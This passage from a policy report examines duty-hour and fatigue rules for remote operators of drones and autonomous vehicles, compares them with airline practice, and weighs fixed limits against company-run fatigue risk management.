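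Most of these rules deal with sleep and long duty. In the summary by Nesthus and colleagues, only the Coast Guard requires a break within the shift. Its drone crews must rest for at least 30 minutes after no more than four hours of continuous flying, and the Coast Guard strongly recommends relieving them every two hours. By comparison, European X-ray screeners may normally look at images for no more than 20 minutes without a pause.

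The services could require drone crews to take more breaks than other pilots, because a drone pilot can hand the controls to a colleague and leave the room. A pilot alone in an aircraft has nobody to take over. Rules copied from crewed aircraft do not make use of the option to hand over.

Even less evidence was available for civilian drone work. The FAA's *Literature Review and Annotated Bibliography* (Durham, Mofle and colleagues, 2020) covered 105 publications from 1990 to 2019. Almost all the research on drone operators' duty time and fatigue came from military and maritime work. By 2021 the FAA had allowed Wing, UPS and Amazon to deliver packages by drone through individual exemptions, "without uniform guidance or regulation to mitigate risks from operator fatigue". Nesthus and colleagues recommended further research as a basis for duty and rest rules. They also expected operators to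 supervise several drones at once, which would need separate rules.

Duty limits designed for one job may not suit a similar one, as research on airline pilots suggests. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance*, written for the EU's aviation safety agency, van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of how this would affect the pilot flying. They found 21 journal articles of adequate quality and ten other reports, but none properly examined the effect of being alone in the cockpit for a long time. They concluded that results from ordinary long-haul flights do not apply to this arrangement, and that nobody knows the best ratio of rest to work.

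They also found very little evidence on how being on call affects a resting pilot, a gap that matters for any cooldown that an emergency can interrupt.

### What lawmakers have focused on

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its findings in March 2026. The senator had asked companies how many hours their assistants work per shift and how they manage fatigue. The report's five main findings cover how often assistants intervene, where they work, which driving licences they hold, how fast their connections are and whether cars reject bad advice, but none concerns hours, breaks or fatigue.

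The senator's planned bill has a similar emphasis. It would set standards for location, connection delay and qualifications, along with "robust reporting requirements" (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A limit on connection delay would not shorten the queue if cars had to wait minutes for help, as they could in a power cut. The reporting requirements could help more if they made companies publish how often cars request help and how long they wait for it.

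China has addressed peak demand more directly. Its regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to the website Human Progress, though they have since relaxed the rule. Human Progress attributes the original requirement to concern for road safety and taxi drivers' jobs.

A fixed ratio of operators to cars limits how long a car can wait, even if all the cars need help at once. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the last car waits 40 seconds when an operator has three cars and 14 minutes when the operator has 43. With one operator for every three cars, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 cars instead of 70, and they would have very little to do. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, people who watched only three cars tended to micromanage them. A one-to-three ratio also would not help an operator who had slept badly.

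Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, these people must be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This is a sensible precaution against complacency, but a reviewer who has approved 200 prompts in an afternoon may be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

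### Fixed limits or fatigue management?

Regulators can set a fixed limit, such as ten hours of duty, or require a company to manage fatigue itself. Under the second approach, usually called fatigue risk management, the company collects data on how tired its staff are and uses it to adjust schedules, breaks and training.

Fixed limits are simple to enforce. An inspector can compare a roster with the rule, and nobody has to admit to being tired. A manager who is short of staff cannot justify an exception by arguing that a particular operator seems fine. But the same limit applies to a quiet day and a frantic one. A limit on duty also does not guarantee sleep. A 2006 review of flight regulations, cited by Nesthus and colleagues, found that the regulations prevented overwork but did little to ensure that pilots slept enough.

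Fatigue management can account for these differences. A company that measured fatigue could give controllers more relief at night, or let X-ray screeners who stay accurate for 40 minutes work longer than those who don't. But the company would be deciding whether someone is too tired to work while also needing that person at work. Outsiders can't easily check its decisions because it holds the data. May Mobility, for example, told Senator Markey that many of its internal metrics and policies are confidential business information.

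The data may also be wrong if staff have a reason to hide fatigue. May Mobility describes its fatigue measures as non-disciplinary, and Aurora promises not to retaliate against people who report fatigue. Under Waymo's programme, employers should not treat the fatigue survey as a measure of performance, but a specialist who is repeatedly fatigued despite support can lose permission to operate the cars. That may be necessary for safety, but it also gives a specialist who needs the job a reason to understate their fatigue by reporting a 5 instead of a 6.

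Airlines use both approaches. A 2010 US law called for airline fatigue plans with nine elements, including training, fatigue reporting, crew monitoring and the existing limits on flight time and duty. The plans therefore add to these limits rather than replace them. In its guidance, the FAA considers evidence on fatigue especially important when an airline wants to exceed the normal limits. The burden of proof is on the airline, and if its data are poor, the normal limits still protect the crew.

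In March 2026, the United States had no federal limit on remote assistants' hours, so companies could choose both the schedule and the evidence that it was safe. The case for a fixed maximum is therefore stronger here than in aviation, even if nobody yet knows the ideal figure. An imperfect maximum could still rule out the worst schedules, and companies could use their own data to set shorter shifts or better breaks.

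None of the schedules and programmes described in this section starts a break because an operator has just been busy, and no company here reports using such a load-based cooldown routinely. May Mobility's breaks depend on time worked, the Coast Guard's on time in flight and Waymo's on signs of fatigue. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are, but responds by changing the number of cars or staff.

Aurora starts recording as soon as an assistant opens the remote assistance software, and May Mobility keeps a database of every assistant's interactions. Either company could probably calculate a running average of utilisation from these records without new sensors, so missing data is probably not the main obstacle. To choose the threshold for a cooldown, the company would also need to know how often assistants make mistakes at each level of utilisation.
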